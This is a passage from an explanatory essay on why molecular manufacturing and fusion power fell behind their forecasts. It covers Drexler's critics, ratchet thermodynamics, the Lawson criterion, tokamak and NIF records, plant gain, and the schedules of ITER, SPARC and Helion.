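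The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an official review, and a National Research Council committee published its findings in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee found Drexler's ideas hard to evaluate because many of the key steps had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It wrote that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it, and that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. It thought that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theory, a recommendation the Foresight Institute welcomed.

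The committee placed Drexler's work in the same tradition as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and designs for a "space elevator" hanging from a cable of carbon nanotubes. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Both proposals rest on calculations about machines their designers could not make, and readers in either period could not have told from the calculations alone which to expect first.

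The committee did extrapolate one exponential trend. If the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving about every five years, factories would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. Eight halvings would take the 90 nanometers of 2006 down to 0.35 nanometers, close to the spacing of atoms in a crystal. But the committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then, which might remove the reason to keep shrinking features. The forecast also concerned patterns on chips, which a factory could print at atomic scale without being able to make a machine that copies itself.

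### The political explanation: money went elsewhere

Jones, writing on Soft Machines two decades after Kurzweil's 2005 forecast, sorted the explanations for the slow progress into political, practical and conceptual ones. Many proponents favor the political explanation, that the scientific establishment kept funding from a rival idea.

They have some evidence. When President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman asking what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. The initiative began with about $500 million, and estimates of its total funding since 2001 run as high as just over $45 billion. The New Atlantis argued that Congress clearly wanted some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing, but that virtually all the funding went to more ordinary research. In 2000, Smalley had also urged senators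 to give chemistry, physics and materials science "a big boost" (AIP 2000).

J. Storrs Hall, a designer of molecular machines, made the fullest case around 2009 in Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised*. He complained that officials had "actively excluded" molecular manufacturing, even though a thousandth of the initiative's budget would have paid for a thorough study of whether it could work. He did not think the rest of the money had been wasted. Researchers were inventing nanoscale switches and motors, but these remained isolated curiosities because nobody had the tools to make them in quantity and assemble them.

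Hall also described a program that a billion dollars a year might have funded from 1989. Engineers would use ordinary machine tools to make a set a quarter of the size, use those to make a set a quarter of that size, and so on, as Feynman had suggested. In 1960 an engineer had built a motor with a radius of 195 micrometers. *Nanosystems* contains a design for one with a radius of 195 nanometers, a thousand times smaller. Getting from one size to the other would take about five reductions by a factor of four. Hall allowed four years for each reduction and thought that a thousand teams would have had at least an even chance of finishing by 2009.

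This plan at least has a measured quantity (size) and a threshold. Its weak point is the four years it allows for each reduction, which Hall got by dividing the 20 years available by the five steps required. Progress might also slow as the devices get smaller. Jones noted that friction and permanent sticking cause many mechanical devices to fail when engineers shrink them toward the nanoscale.

Some who favor the political explanation blame a loss of government ability more than hostility. They say that Drexler had counted on governments that could still run projects like the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that the United States had lost that ability by the 1970s.

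Jones found the political explanation unconvincing. He pointed out that proving a Nobel laureate wrong makes a scientist's career, and that an American quarrel would not have stopped laboratories elsewhere, such as in China, from making assemblers if they were easy. In the discussion below Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he denied that a conspiracy was blocking funding and said few scientists applied for it because few thought the idea had any chance of working. As a referee, he said, he would reject a $50 million proposal for molecular manufacturing but recommend $2 million for preliminary studies. According to MIT Technology Review, Drexler joked in 1998 that he had never been refused a federal grant because he had never applied for one.

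The lack of funding applications is weaker evidence than Jones suggests, since researchers may not apply for money they expect a panel to refuse. The absence of a rival program abroad is harder to dismiss. Lack of money probably explains why there were so few experiments, but it doesn't show that more would have succeeded. Fusion researchers, who also blame their budgets, could at least point to a plan with costs and dates. In 2015 Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organized and focused effort might achieve them. That second claim can't be tested because nobody made such an effort.

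### The practical explanation: the work was harder than it looked

According to Jones, many experimental scientists liked Drexler's ideas but thought he had underestimated the practical difficulties. Jones listed these difficulties in 2005 as six challenges, each with research that could test it.

Several objections concern the machine parts themselves. Drawings of molecular gears show clusters of atoms with strained bonds, and a large share of the atoms lie on the surface. Real surfaces often rearrange into a different structure, and some tiny diamonds form a coating resembling graphite. Designers had assumed that a cluster would be stable if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was badly distorted. Heat also keeps both the parts and their supports moving, although simulations often fix the supports in place. *Nanosystems* calculates that the tip of a positioning arm would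 wander by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepted that such an arm needs this much accuracy, but doubted it would be enough for a complicated machine.

Friction was another problem, because small machines have a lot of surface for their volume. In the cases Jones could check against detailed simulations, Drexler's estimates of friction were much too low. Friction heats the parts, which makes them jostle more and helps strained ones rearrange. The jostling would also be a problem for the proposed electric motor, which relies on electrons jumping across a tiny gap. The current changes exponentially with the width of the gap, so the parts on either side would have to stay very precisely in place.

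The inside of a nanofactory would also need to stay an almost perfect vacuum while the factory took in raw material and delivered products, since a stray molecule could react with the machinery and ruin it. Cells have pumps that admit one kind of molecule and keep out others, but cells tolerate some mistakes, while a nanofactory would have to exclude water and oxygen almost completely. The last item on the list was the construction problem, for which Jones thought nobody had a concrete plan.

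Proponents had answered some of these points at a public debate that summer, which Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) recorded in *Nanotechnology*. Hall said that simulations showed some designs working with well over 99% efficiency. He also admitted that the available models of the forces between atoms often gave very poor results, and that he would not trust his own model until experiments confirmed it. David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, agreed that present technology could not keep contamination out. He argued that a system able to build atom by atom could, but this answer works only if somebody already has such a system.

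During the debate, Jones said he could imagine the technology working in a very high vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero. The Ottawa team works at four degrees, so its results come from almost exactly the conditions he had conceded, and they do not address most of his list.

### What driving a ratchet harder can and cannot fix

Thermal noise can sound like either a fatal objection or a routine nuisance. A ratchet makes a good test case. Suppose that a molecular ratchet feeds parts into a factory and moves forward one notch at a time. Random collisions and vibrations sometimes knock it back a notch. If the ratchet gives up energy ΔE as heat with each forward step, then

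backward steps / forward steps = e^(−ΔE/kT)

where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion and T is now the temperature. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10^−21 joules.

The table applies this to the 5 × 10^25 atoms of a one-kilogram carbon object, on the generous assumption that each atom needs only one ratchet step.

| Energy given up per step | Backward steps per forward step | Backward steps for the whole object | Heat released |
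|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kT | 5 × 10^−5 | 2 × 10^21 | 2 million joules |
| 20 kT | 2 × 10^−9 | 10^17 | 4 million joules |
| 40 kT | 4 × 10^−18 | 200 million | 8 million joules |
| 60 kT | 9 × 10^−27 | Fewer than one | 12 million joules |

As the energy used per step increases, the total heat rises in proportion, but the number of reversals falls exponentially. At 60 kT per step, the factory would probably finish the object with no reversals. If it took 10,000 seconds, the ratchets would give off about 1.2 kilowatts, roughly as much as a small electric heater. A design that needed 100 steps per atom would give off more than 120 kilowatts, which would be hard to remove from a desktop machine. Even so, proponents are right that preventing backward steps is an engineering problem and that physics does not forbid a reliable ratchet.

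The extra energy does nothing to hold the parts still. A part on a springy support wanders from its place by a typical distance of

√(kT/s)

where s is the stiffness of the support. The driving energy does not appear in this formula. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, the part wanders by 0.02 nanometers. With 0.1 newtons per meter, it wanders by 0.2 nanometers, which is more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond, so it could easily react at the wrong atom. This is why Drexler wanted materials like diamond. Cooling helps less than one might hope, since going from room temperature to that of liquid nitrogen only halves the distance.

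A strongly driven ratchet also pushes an empty slot or a wrong molecule forward as firmly as the right molecule. If a stray molecule has stuck to the mechanism, the added force may tear something off. Preventing reversals therefore does not solve contamination, unstable surfaces or the construction problem.

### The conceptual explanation: the wrong lesson from biology

Enough patient work might overcome the practical difficulties, but Jones's conceptual explanation suggests that a large assembler program would have pursued the wrong design. He accepts that cells prove a sophisticated nanotechnology is possible, but denies that they prove Drexler's version is possible, because biological machines work on different principles.

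Ordinary machines obey Newton's law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. A heavy wheel keeps turning after the engine stops. For a protein in water, inertia hardly matters, and a better description is

γ · v = F + R(t)

where v is the protein's velocity, γ measures the drag of the water, F is any steady force and R(t) is the random push of the surrounding molecules. When F stops, the motion it caused stops almost at once, but the random pushes, known as Brownian motion, never do. Surfaces at this scale also attract each other strongly.

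An engineer in Drexler's tradition treats all of this as trouble and uses stiff materials to resist it, whereas cells use it. In self-assembly, molecules with sticky patches bump into each other at random until matching patches meet and hold. Muscles contract because collisions with water molecules make their proteins change shape. Scott and colleagues record Jones's example of ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's energy-carrying molecule and wastes less than 5% of the energy it converts. Jones thought that a robot able to work inside the body would end up looking something like a bacterium.

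Hall drew the opposite lesson from the same enzyme, ATP synthase, which has a rotating shaft. The propellers of bacteria also turn on a shaft, whereas larger animals such as cats and dogs have no wheels. He took this as a sign that mechanical engineering suits the nanoscale particularly well. Drexler had already argued in 1981 that evolution is a poor guide to the limits of design, because it can reach only what small steps lead to. Wires, for example, carry signals faster than nerves do, even though evolution didn't produce them.

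The conceptual objection is strongest for robots in the bloodstream. Jones said that it applies to warm, wet surroundings and that a cold vacuum imposes different constraints. A sealed, dry nanofactory could therefore escape the objection, but it would have to be built first. Drexler's preferred route begins with soft machines in water and ends with hard machines in a vacuum. Jones could not see how anyone would get from one to the other, because the environments and design styles have so little in common.

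Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the move away from working in liquid would be gradual. Engineers would introduce mechanical transport while the liquid was still there, and remove the liquid only as their machines took over its functions. He had written little about this stage, though it arguably needs a plan most.

Soft designs also have limits. The National Research Council explained that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the share of good products shrinks as the number of parts grows. Cells overcome this with extra machinery that sorts parts and repairs errors, so a design that copied biology would need much of its complexity.

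### What the different routes had produced by 2026

The soft route has produced more useful results. Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers write DNA sequences that fold and join into chosen shapes. This gives them something like the digital control over matter that Drexler wanted, but according to Soft Machines, it works only with a restricted range of materials and has reached laboratory demonstrations rather than mass use. Size is another limit. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, said that researchers had very little idea how to scale self-assembled structures from 20 nanometers to a millimeter.

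Lipid nanoparticles, the carriers in the messenger RNA vaccines, have reached billions of people. A soft design can be used this widely when it has one well-defined job and a large market.

Positional chemistry, the direct placement of atoms, is still far smaller in scale but has advanced faster than at least one skeptic expected. Moriarty said in 2014 that nobody had built a three-dimensional object atom by atom with every atom under control. His optimistic estimate was that researchers might build small ones in about 30 years, around 2044. The Ottawa team was already stacking pairs of carbon atoms on top of one another in 2026. Moriarty had also expected silicon to be easier to work with than diamond-like carbon, and the team builds its carbon structures on silicon.

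These stacks are only a few atoms high, and the rest of Moriarty's forecast still looks reasonable. He thought advanced molecular manufacturing was extremely unlikely to arrive before such small objects did. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) still placed the technology in its early stages, with uses limited to specialized fields.

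### Whether AI would remove the obstacle

Kurzweil predicted that molecular nanotechnology would arrive a few years before superhuman AI, but many people in Silicon Valley now expect advanced AI to come first and then develop nanotechnology quickly. Jones doubts that AI would develop it quickly. He wrote that AI might plausibly end the delay if politics had caused it, but that it is not clear AI would help if Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology.

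AI has already solved one problem on Drexler's original path. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts how natural proteins fold, which chemists could not do in 1981, and similar programs help design new proteins. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Nobody has comparable data on reactions guided by mechanical tools, so an AI working on assemblers would need many new experiments or much better simulations. It could choose the experiments well and run microscopes around the clock, which would ease several of Jones's practical problems.

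A conceptual obstacle is different because more skill at carrying out a flawed design does not fix the flaw. An AI could not stop water molecules from colliding with a gear, though it might find a way that people have missed to get from soft machines to hard ones. It might also abandon gears and design soft machines to do some of the same jobs. Jones predicted in 2005 that a radical and powerful nanotechnology would come from learning nature's methods, so his doubt about AI applies to Drexler's design and not to everything Drexler hoped to do with it.

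## Fusion: why a record in the plasma is not a power station

Fusion researchers, unlike the proponents of molecular manufacturing, have had a measured quantity with a known threshold. This quantity, the triple product, combines a plasma's density, temperature and ability to hold heat in a single number. Between 1969 and 1995 the tokamak record rose almost 40,000-fold, and another factor of about six would have been enough for a power plant. No tokamak has broken the 1995 record. Breaking it would not by itself produce electricity, because the triple product describes only the plasma.

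### Lawson's condition

In 1955, the year of Bhabha's forecast, a young British engineer named John Lawson calculated what a fusion reactor would have to achieve. According to ITER's newsletter, his colleagues were optimistic, but he wanted to work it out for himself. He compared the energy that fusion releases with the energy needed to heat the plasma and keep it hot. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) gives the full derivation.

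Suppose that each cubic meter of plasma contains n nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, at temperature T. The neutrons from fusion escape, so only the helium nuclei heat the plasma. They supply a power per cubic meter of

(n²/4) · R · E

where E is the energy of one helium nucleus and R is a reaction rate that depends on the temperature. The plasma holds 3nT of heat per cubic meter. If its energy confinement time is τ, that heat leaks out at a rate of 3nT/τ. The plasma stays hot without outside help if the helium supplies at least as much heat as leaks away:

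n · τ ≥ 12T / (R · E).

This is the Lawson condition for ignition, leaving out the energy that the plasma also loses as radiation. Multiplying both sides by T gives

n · T · τ ≥ 12T² / (R · E)

and the left-hand side is the triple product. The extra T helps because R grows roughly as T² between about 115 and 230 million degrees Celsius. Over that range the right-hand side hardly changes, so one threshold will do for all of it.

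Physicists give T in thousands of electron volts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Wurzel and Hsu calculated that, with radiation losses included, deuterium and tritium can ignite at a triple product of 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ and a temperature of 14 keV. A gain of 1 requires 4.6 × 10²⁰, a little less than a sixth as much. These figures assume a perfectly uniform plasma. For a real tokamak, Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* puts the threshold for a power plant at about 5 × 10²¹, measured at the center, where the plasma is hottest.

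### From a calm plasma to the tokamak records

Lyman Spitzer, the Princeton physicist who started one of the first American fusion programs in 1951, assumed that each particle in a plasma would move independently and flow smoothly along the magnetic field. He planned three machines of increasing size. He expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if it was, to have the third machine running within a decade as something close to a prototype power reactor.

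The first machine reached about half the temperature Spitzer expected and lost its plasma much faster than theory predicted. The second reached a million degrees but leaked just as badly. Spitzer described "shimmies and wiggles and turbulences", according to IFP. The charged particles in a plasma create electric and magnetic fields that push on nearby particles, and a small ripple can grow until the plasma hits the wall. Researchers kept discovering new instabilities, and hotter plasmas seemed to escape faster.

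Researchers struggled even to tell what a machine had done. In 1957 British researchers announced that they had achieved fusion in a device called ZETA, then withdrew the claim a few months later. The neutrons they had detected were real but came from unstable patches, not from an evenly heated plasma. As late as the mid-1960s, nobody knew whether a plasma would stay in place long enough to be useful.

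In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their tokamak had reached about 10 million degrees, ten times what Spitzer's largest machine had managed. Western researchers suspected a mistake like ZETA's, so the Soviets invited a British team to bring a new laser thermometer to Moscow, and in 1969 the British confirmed the result. The 10 million degrees was the temperature of the electrons, while the nuclei, which do the fusing, were at about 3.5 million.

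The table compares values from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) with the power-plant threshold of 5 × 10²¹.

| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Compared with a power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5.6 million times too low |
| Model C, Spitzer's third machine | 1969 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 50 million times too low |
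| T-3 tokamak, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 250,000 times too low |
| PLT tokamak, Princeton | 1976 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,600 times too low |
| Alcator C tokamak, MIT | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 42 times too low |
| JET tokamak, Britain | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 8 times too low |
| TFTR tokamak, Princeton | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 6 times too low |
| JET | 2021 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 23 times too low |
| ITER tokamak, France | 2039 (projected) | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 times the threshold |

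Much of the rise between 1969 and 1995 came from building bigger machines. Heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, and experimenters found that doubling a tokamak's radius might lengthen confinement about fourfold. They relied on such rules of thumb, known as scaling laws, without knowing why they held. Some gains were accidental. In 1982 a German team discovered H-mode, a state in which the plasma suddenly holds its heat much better, and in 1986 Princeton's researchers doubled their confinement time after cleaning the vessel unusually well. The Japanese tokamak JT-60 could not enter H-mode until engineers rebuilt it, and nobody understood why.

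The theory took much longer. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Swiss team has only now published a model that reliably predicts how much heating power a tokamak needs to enter H-mode. For most of its history, then, the curve summarized past results, and nobody could derive the next point from first principles.

From T-3 to TFTR, the record doubled every 1.7 years on average. At that pace, the remaining sixfold increase would have taken less than five years, and a tokamak would have reached power-plant conditions by about 2000. The missing step was a larger tokamak, which governments did not pay for in the 1990s. Two machines now under construction are designed to reach those conditions: SPARC, a privately funded American tokamak, in 2027, and ITER in 2039.

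Some useful work since then also doesn't show in the flat curve. JET's operators replaced its carbon wall with beryllium and tungsten, the materials then planned for ITER. According to Inference (2022), atoms from the new wall got into the plasma and cooled it, and the team needed years to recover JET's earlier performance. The essay calls the period one of "stagnation and retreat", because JET in 2021 still fell short of its own 1997 records for power and gain. Wurzel and Hsu point out that the later experiments were meant to produce longer pulses and rehearse for ITER, not to break those records. In 2023 JET released 69 megajoules in one pulse, the most of any fusion experiment. Both accounts are accurate, because JET spent two decades learning to operate with a more practical wall, which did not raise the triple product.

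### The comparison with Moore's law

Fusion researchers have often compared their progress to that of computer chips. Physics World reported that the performance of fusion plasmas had doubled every 1.8 years, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled every two years. The energy of particle accelerators doubled every three. FuseNet, a European network for fusion education, plots the triple product and computer chips on the same graph. The 1.8-year doubling time is sound up to the mid-1990s, since it nearly matches the 1.7 years from Wurzel and Hsu's data.

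Brian Potter, who wrote IFP's history of fusion, considers the comparison with Moore's law misleading. Chips were already useful when Moore's law began, so each doubling improved a working product, whereas a machine that barely works is still close to useless after its performance doubles. Potter therefore compares fusion with other technologies in their first years, when they were also close to useless. The last column below converts his figures into doubling times.

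| Technology | Start | Finish | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's light bulb, life of the filament | 14.5 hours (1879) | Nearly 1,400 hours (1880) | Under 2 months |
| Marconi's radio, range | 30 feet (1894) | 2,100 miles (1901) | 4.5 months |
| Fission reactors, power | 0.5 watts (1942) | 10 million watts (1954) | 6 months |
| Tokamaks, triple product | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ (1969) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ (1995) | 1.7 years |

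On this view, it is remarkable that anyone kept funding fusion. Potter thinks private investors would have given up once Spitzer's expectation of a calm plasma proved wrong. Spitzer himself had expected the work to stop in that case.

The comparison is a little unfair to fusion. The other three technologies all succeeded, and inventions that improved slowly and then failed would look worse. The fission figure also makes fission look better than it should, because physicists deliberately ran the first reactor at low power, as it had no cooling system and almost no shielding. Potter accepts that fusion does better if progress is measured from when scientists began to study the underlying phenomenon. Marconi needed seven years to send a radio signal across the Atlantic, but he drew on decades of other people's research into electricity, whereas fusion researchers had to work out the physics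 of hot plasmas while they were building the machines.

Slow doubling explains why fusion had so little to show in its first decades, but even at 1.7 years per doubling, tokamaks would have passed the threshold a quarter of a century ago. The continued lack of a power station must therefore be due to the halt after 1995 and to everything a power station needs apart from a good plasma.

### Scientific gain and plant gain

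A high triple product does not even guarantee a high scientific gain (Q), the ratio of fusion energy to heating energy. TFTR's record plasma of February 1995 had a Q of 0.16, although the same machine had reached 0.28 nine months earlier with a triple product a third lower. The record plasma was at about 500 million degrees, which raised its triple product but was well above the range where extra heat helps raise Q. JET achieved the best Q of any tokamak, 0.63, in 1997 without setting a triple-product record. MagLIF, a Sandia National Laboratories experiment that crushes a magnetized cylinder of fuel, passed a triple product of 10²¹ in 2018 but was still far from a gain of 1 because its fuel reached only 30 million degrees.

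Plant gain, the electricity a plant produces divided by all the electricity it consumes, is a harder test. Wurzel and Hsu's formulas lead to a simple relation between the two. Let a be the share of the plant's electricity that reaches the fuel as heating, and b the share of the resulting heat that the plant turns back into electricity. Then

plant gain = a · b · (Q + 1).

The 1 is there because the heating energy also comes out as heat. Lawson's target fits this formula. He assumed that b would be one third and ignored losses in the heating system, which makes a equal to 1. He concluded that a "useful" reactor needed an energy gain above 2.

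With more realistic values of 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b, a plant needs a Q of 4 just to power itself. At a Q of 10 it would generate 2.2 times the electricity it used, and at 20, 4.2 times. A real plant would do somewhat worse, because it also has to run pumps, magnets and refrigerators. Wurzel and Hsu suggest that practical fusion power will probably take a Q of at least 20 with magnets, or 100 with lasers.

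Laser fusion needs a higher Q because lasers waste so much electricity, and those at the National Ignition Facility are an extreme case. In its December 2022 shot, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, for a Q of about 1.5. But the lasers drew roughly 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), so they were only about 0.5% efficient. If a power plant had captured the heat and turned 40% of it into electricity, its plant gain would have been about 0.005. Breaking even with the same lasers would take a Q of around 500. With lasers that were 10% efficient, a Q of 100 could give a plant gain of about 4.

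The facility had missed its 2012 target for ignition by a decade. Its first shots with fusion fuel released about 2.5 kilojoules, far less than computer simulations had predicted. In 2011 Steven Koonin, then the US Energy Department's under secretary for science, conceded that ignition was "proving more elusive than hoped" and might require a scientific discovery. Over the next decade, researchers fired hundreds of shots, varying the capsule, the metal can around it and the timing of the 192 beams.

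Extrapolating from past results can make a forecast too late as well as too early. The facility's best yield rose from 25 kilojoules in 2014 to 170 in early 2021, doubling about every two and a half years. At that pace it would have reached 1.3 megajoules in about 2028, but it did so in August 2021, six months after the 170-kilojoule result. The fuel had crossed a threshold at which helium nuclei heated it faster than it could cool, and the extra heat caused more fusion, which produced more heat.

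The triple product did not reflect this jump. Wurzel and Hsu list a shot from August 2017 with a triple product of 1.7 × 10²² and a Q of 0.03. The shot of August 2021 had a slightly lower triple product, 1.6 × 10²², and a Q of 0.69. Past ignition, the triple product can even fall as the gain rises, because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu now recommend tracking Q directly for experiments of this kind.

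The facility's highest yield is 8.6 megajoules, from April 2025, with a Q of 4.13. In *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated January 2026), John Holdren, a Harvard physicist who advised President Barack Obama on science, calculates how much electricity that yield could generate. Even with generous assumptions about efficiency, it would be about an eightieth of the electricity the shot used.

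Holdren makes the same calculation for JET. Its record pulse of 2023 averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power, enough to generate about 7 megawatts of electricity, while the site drew about 500 megawatts. That is a shortfall of a factor of 70, whereas the scientific gain of about a third corresponds to a factor of only three. The larger figure overstates the distance to a power plant, because JET's copper magnets used a lot of electricity that superconducting magnets would save. But readers would not have learned of it from a press release about the plasma.

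### What a power station needs besides a good plasma

If a tokamak reached a Q of 20, its owners would still have to keep it running, fuel it, repair it and sell its electricity at a competitive price. Improving the triple product does little to help with any of these tasks, and the neutron damage that makes repairs necessary gets worse as fusion power rises.

Neutrons carry 80% of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion. They have no charge, so magnets can't stop them from hitting the reactor walls. There they knock atoms out of place, which weakens most structural materials. They also make steel and many other metals radioactive. Holdren thinks plants might have to replace parts of the reactor so often that they could not make money. Engineers have gained little experience of handling this damage from existing experiments, because none has produced fusion power for more than a few seconds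 at a time.

**Tritium.** Almost no tritium occurs in nature, so a fusion plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons are bound to miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material that multiplies neutrons, or the plant will slowly run out of fuel. A reactor producing a gigawatt of fusion power for a year would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium, while JET used about a tenth of a gram per shot. Researchers have so far bred tritium only in laboratory conditions, according to TechSpot.

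**Continuous running.** Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds. He told the *Financial Times* that nobody could sell power from such an intermittent source. In JET's long pulse of 2021, output fell by a third in five seconds. Tokamaks are also prone to disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and dumps its energy into the wall.

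Laser fusion is much further from a working power plant. The National Ignition Facility manages two shots a day at best, and Holdren estimates that a power plant would need about ten a second, some 400,000 times as many. He recalls that each fuel capsule cost around $10,000. Under his generous assumptions about converting fusion energy to electricity, the record shot of April 2025 would have yielded 1.4 kilowatt-hours, worth perhaps 20 cents. A plant could pay no more than a few cents per capsule.

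**Repair time and cost.** Mohamed Abdou, a fusion engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, has warned that a single failure inside the plasma chamber could shut down a plant for months. This matters a great deal for the price of electricity because fusion fuel would cost very little. Most of the expense lies in building and maintaining the plant, and the owners have to pay it whether or not the plant is running. The cost per megawatt-hour is roughly

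C = F / (8,760 · P · u)

where F is the fixed cost per year, P is the electrical output in megawatts, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and u is the share of the time that the plant runs. If a chamber lasts L months and takes M months to replace, u is at most L/(L + M).

An imaginary fusion plant with an output of 1,000 megawatts and fixed costs of $800 million a year would produce electricity at $91 per megawatt-hour if it never stopped. If its chamber takes six months to replace, the cost rises to $114 when each chamber lasts two years and to $183 when each lasts only six months. The plasma is equally good in all three cases. Only long tests with intense neutrons will show which case is closest to the truth.

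Fusion's supporters can answer some of this. Wurzel and Hsu note that most private companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than the tokamak because they expect those designs to be simpler and cheaper. Some plan to use fuels that release fewer neutrons. Potter also argues that better superconductors, computers and lasers have made reactors easier to design than they were in the 1990s, and that competition among dozens of companies could create suppliers for the parts they all need. But the alternative fuels require hotter plasmas and higher triple products, so they make the physics harder while making the engineering easier. Potter's own objection to fusion is that most designs would still boil water to drive a turbine, using a heat source far more complicated than a gas burner.

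The forecasts of experienced physicists reflect the length of this list. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, though he says he has not followed the field closely since 2017. The *Inference* essay called practical fusion power unlikely within half a century. Cowley is by far the most optimistic of the three about the plasma, but his date for a commercial reactor is hardly earlier than Holdren's.

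### Current schedules

ITER has the longest record of delay. Its first plan, finished in 1997, was for a machine that would ignite its plasma, cost $10 billion and be complete in 2008. After the United States pulled out, the remaining partners settled on a smaller design at half the price, with a target Q of 10 and no ignition. Work began in 2006, with the machine due to start in 2016. By July 2024, IFP was giving a completion date of 2035. Completion was 11 years away in both 1997 and 2024. Wurzel and Hsu now put its full-performance plasma in 2039, following the schedule ITER announced in 2024. ITER will test lithium blankets and long pulses, but it has no turbine and will not generate electricity.

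**SPARC**, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, is a much smaller tokamak than ITER, with stronger magnets. The pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of its strength, so doubling the field allows about four times the pressure. The company, founded in 2018, plans to hold its plasma for a fifth as long as ITER but at four times the density and the same temperature, which would give it about 80% of ITER's triple product.

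On August 28, 2026 the company said that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", and Wurzel and Hsu list its high-gain plasma for 2027. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, sets out the company's reasons for expecting a Q above 1:

- The magnets were the part that outside experts doubted most, and the company has now tested 13 of the main ones with nearly identical results.
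- The design aims for a Q above 10, so the plasma could fall well short and still pass 1.
- Operators can reach 1 in more than one way. They can run the magnets at full strength with an ordinary plasma, or at lower strength in H-mode.

This is a company's case for its own machine, but the margin is real. A tenfold shortfall from the design would be worse than anything JET or TFTR suffered, though the National Ignition Facility did suffer one, and simulations had supported its design too. The *Inference* essay cited that precedent in 2022, along with the enormous mechanical stress on strong magnets packed into a tight ring. It also predicted that SPARC would miss its original date of the mid-2020s for a first plasma. SPARC will not generate electricity. For its planned power plant, ARC, the company would have to solve the problems of walls, tritium and repair.

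Helion, a company in Washington state, made the boldest promise. It said that its prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, and that its first commercial plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft from 2028. In Helion's machines, two rings of plasma collide at more than a million miles an hour, and magnets squeeze the merged plasma until it fuses. As the plasma expands again, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils, so the machine doesn't use a steam turbine.

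Neuhauser (2026) reported in September, in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, that Helion had weakened both promises. The goal for Polaris is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which is possible at any plant gain, rather than net electricity, which requires a plant gain above 1. Helion explained on its website that the industry had defined "net electricity" poorly and that the term had caused confusion, although other developers use it routinely. Helion also used to say there that Orion would be producing electricity by 2028 and would reach at least 50 megawatts after an initial period. It now says that the plant will "begin initial operations" in 2028, without defining them. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts that year, and Neuhauser reports that full power will not come before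 2029 or 2030. Helion's contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that includes supplying any power.

Two papers published in 2026 give reasons to doubt that the design can work at all. Timothée Nicolas, a plasma physicist, calculated that a reactor like Polaris would probably release too little fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that some of Helion's assumptions seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude", though he placed himself at the pessimistic end of the field. The design also depends on keeping the electrons much cooler than the nuclei, because hot electrons radiate energy away. Karl Lackner, also a plasma physicist, found that this temperature difference would probably not last in a power plant.

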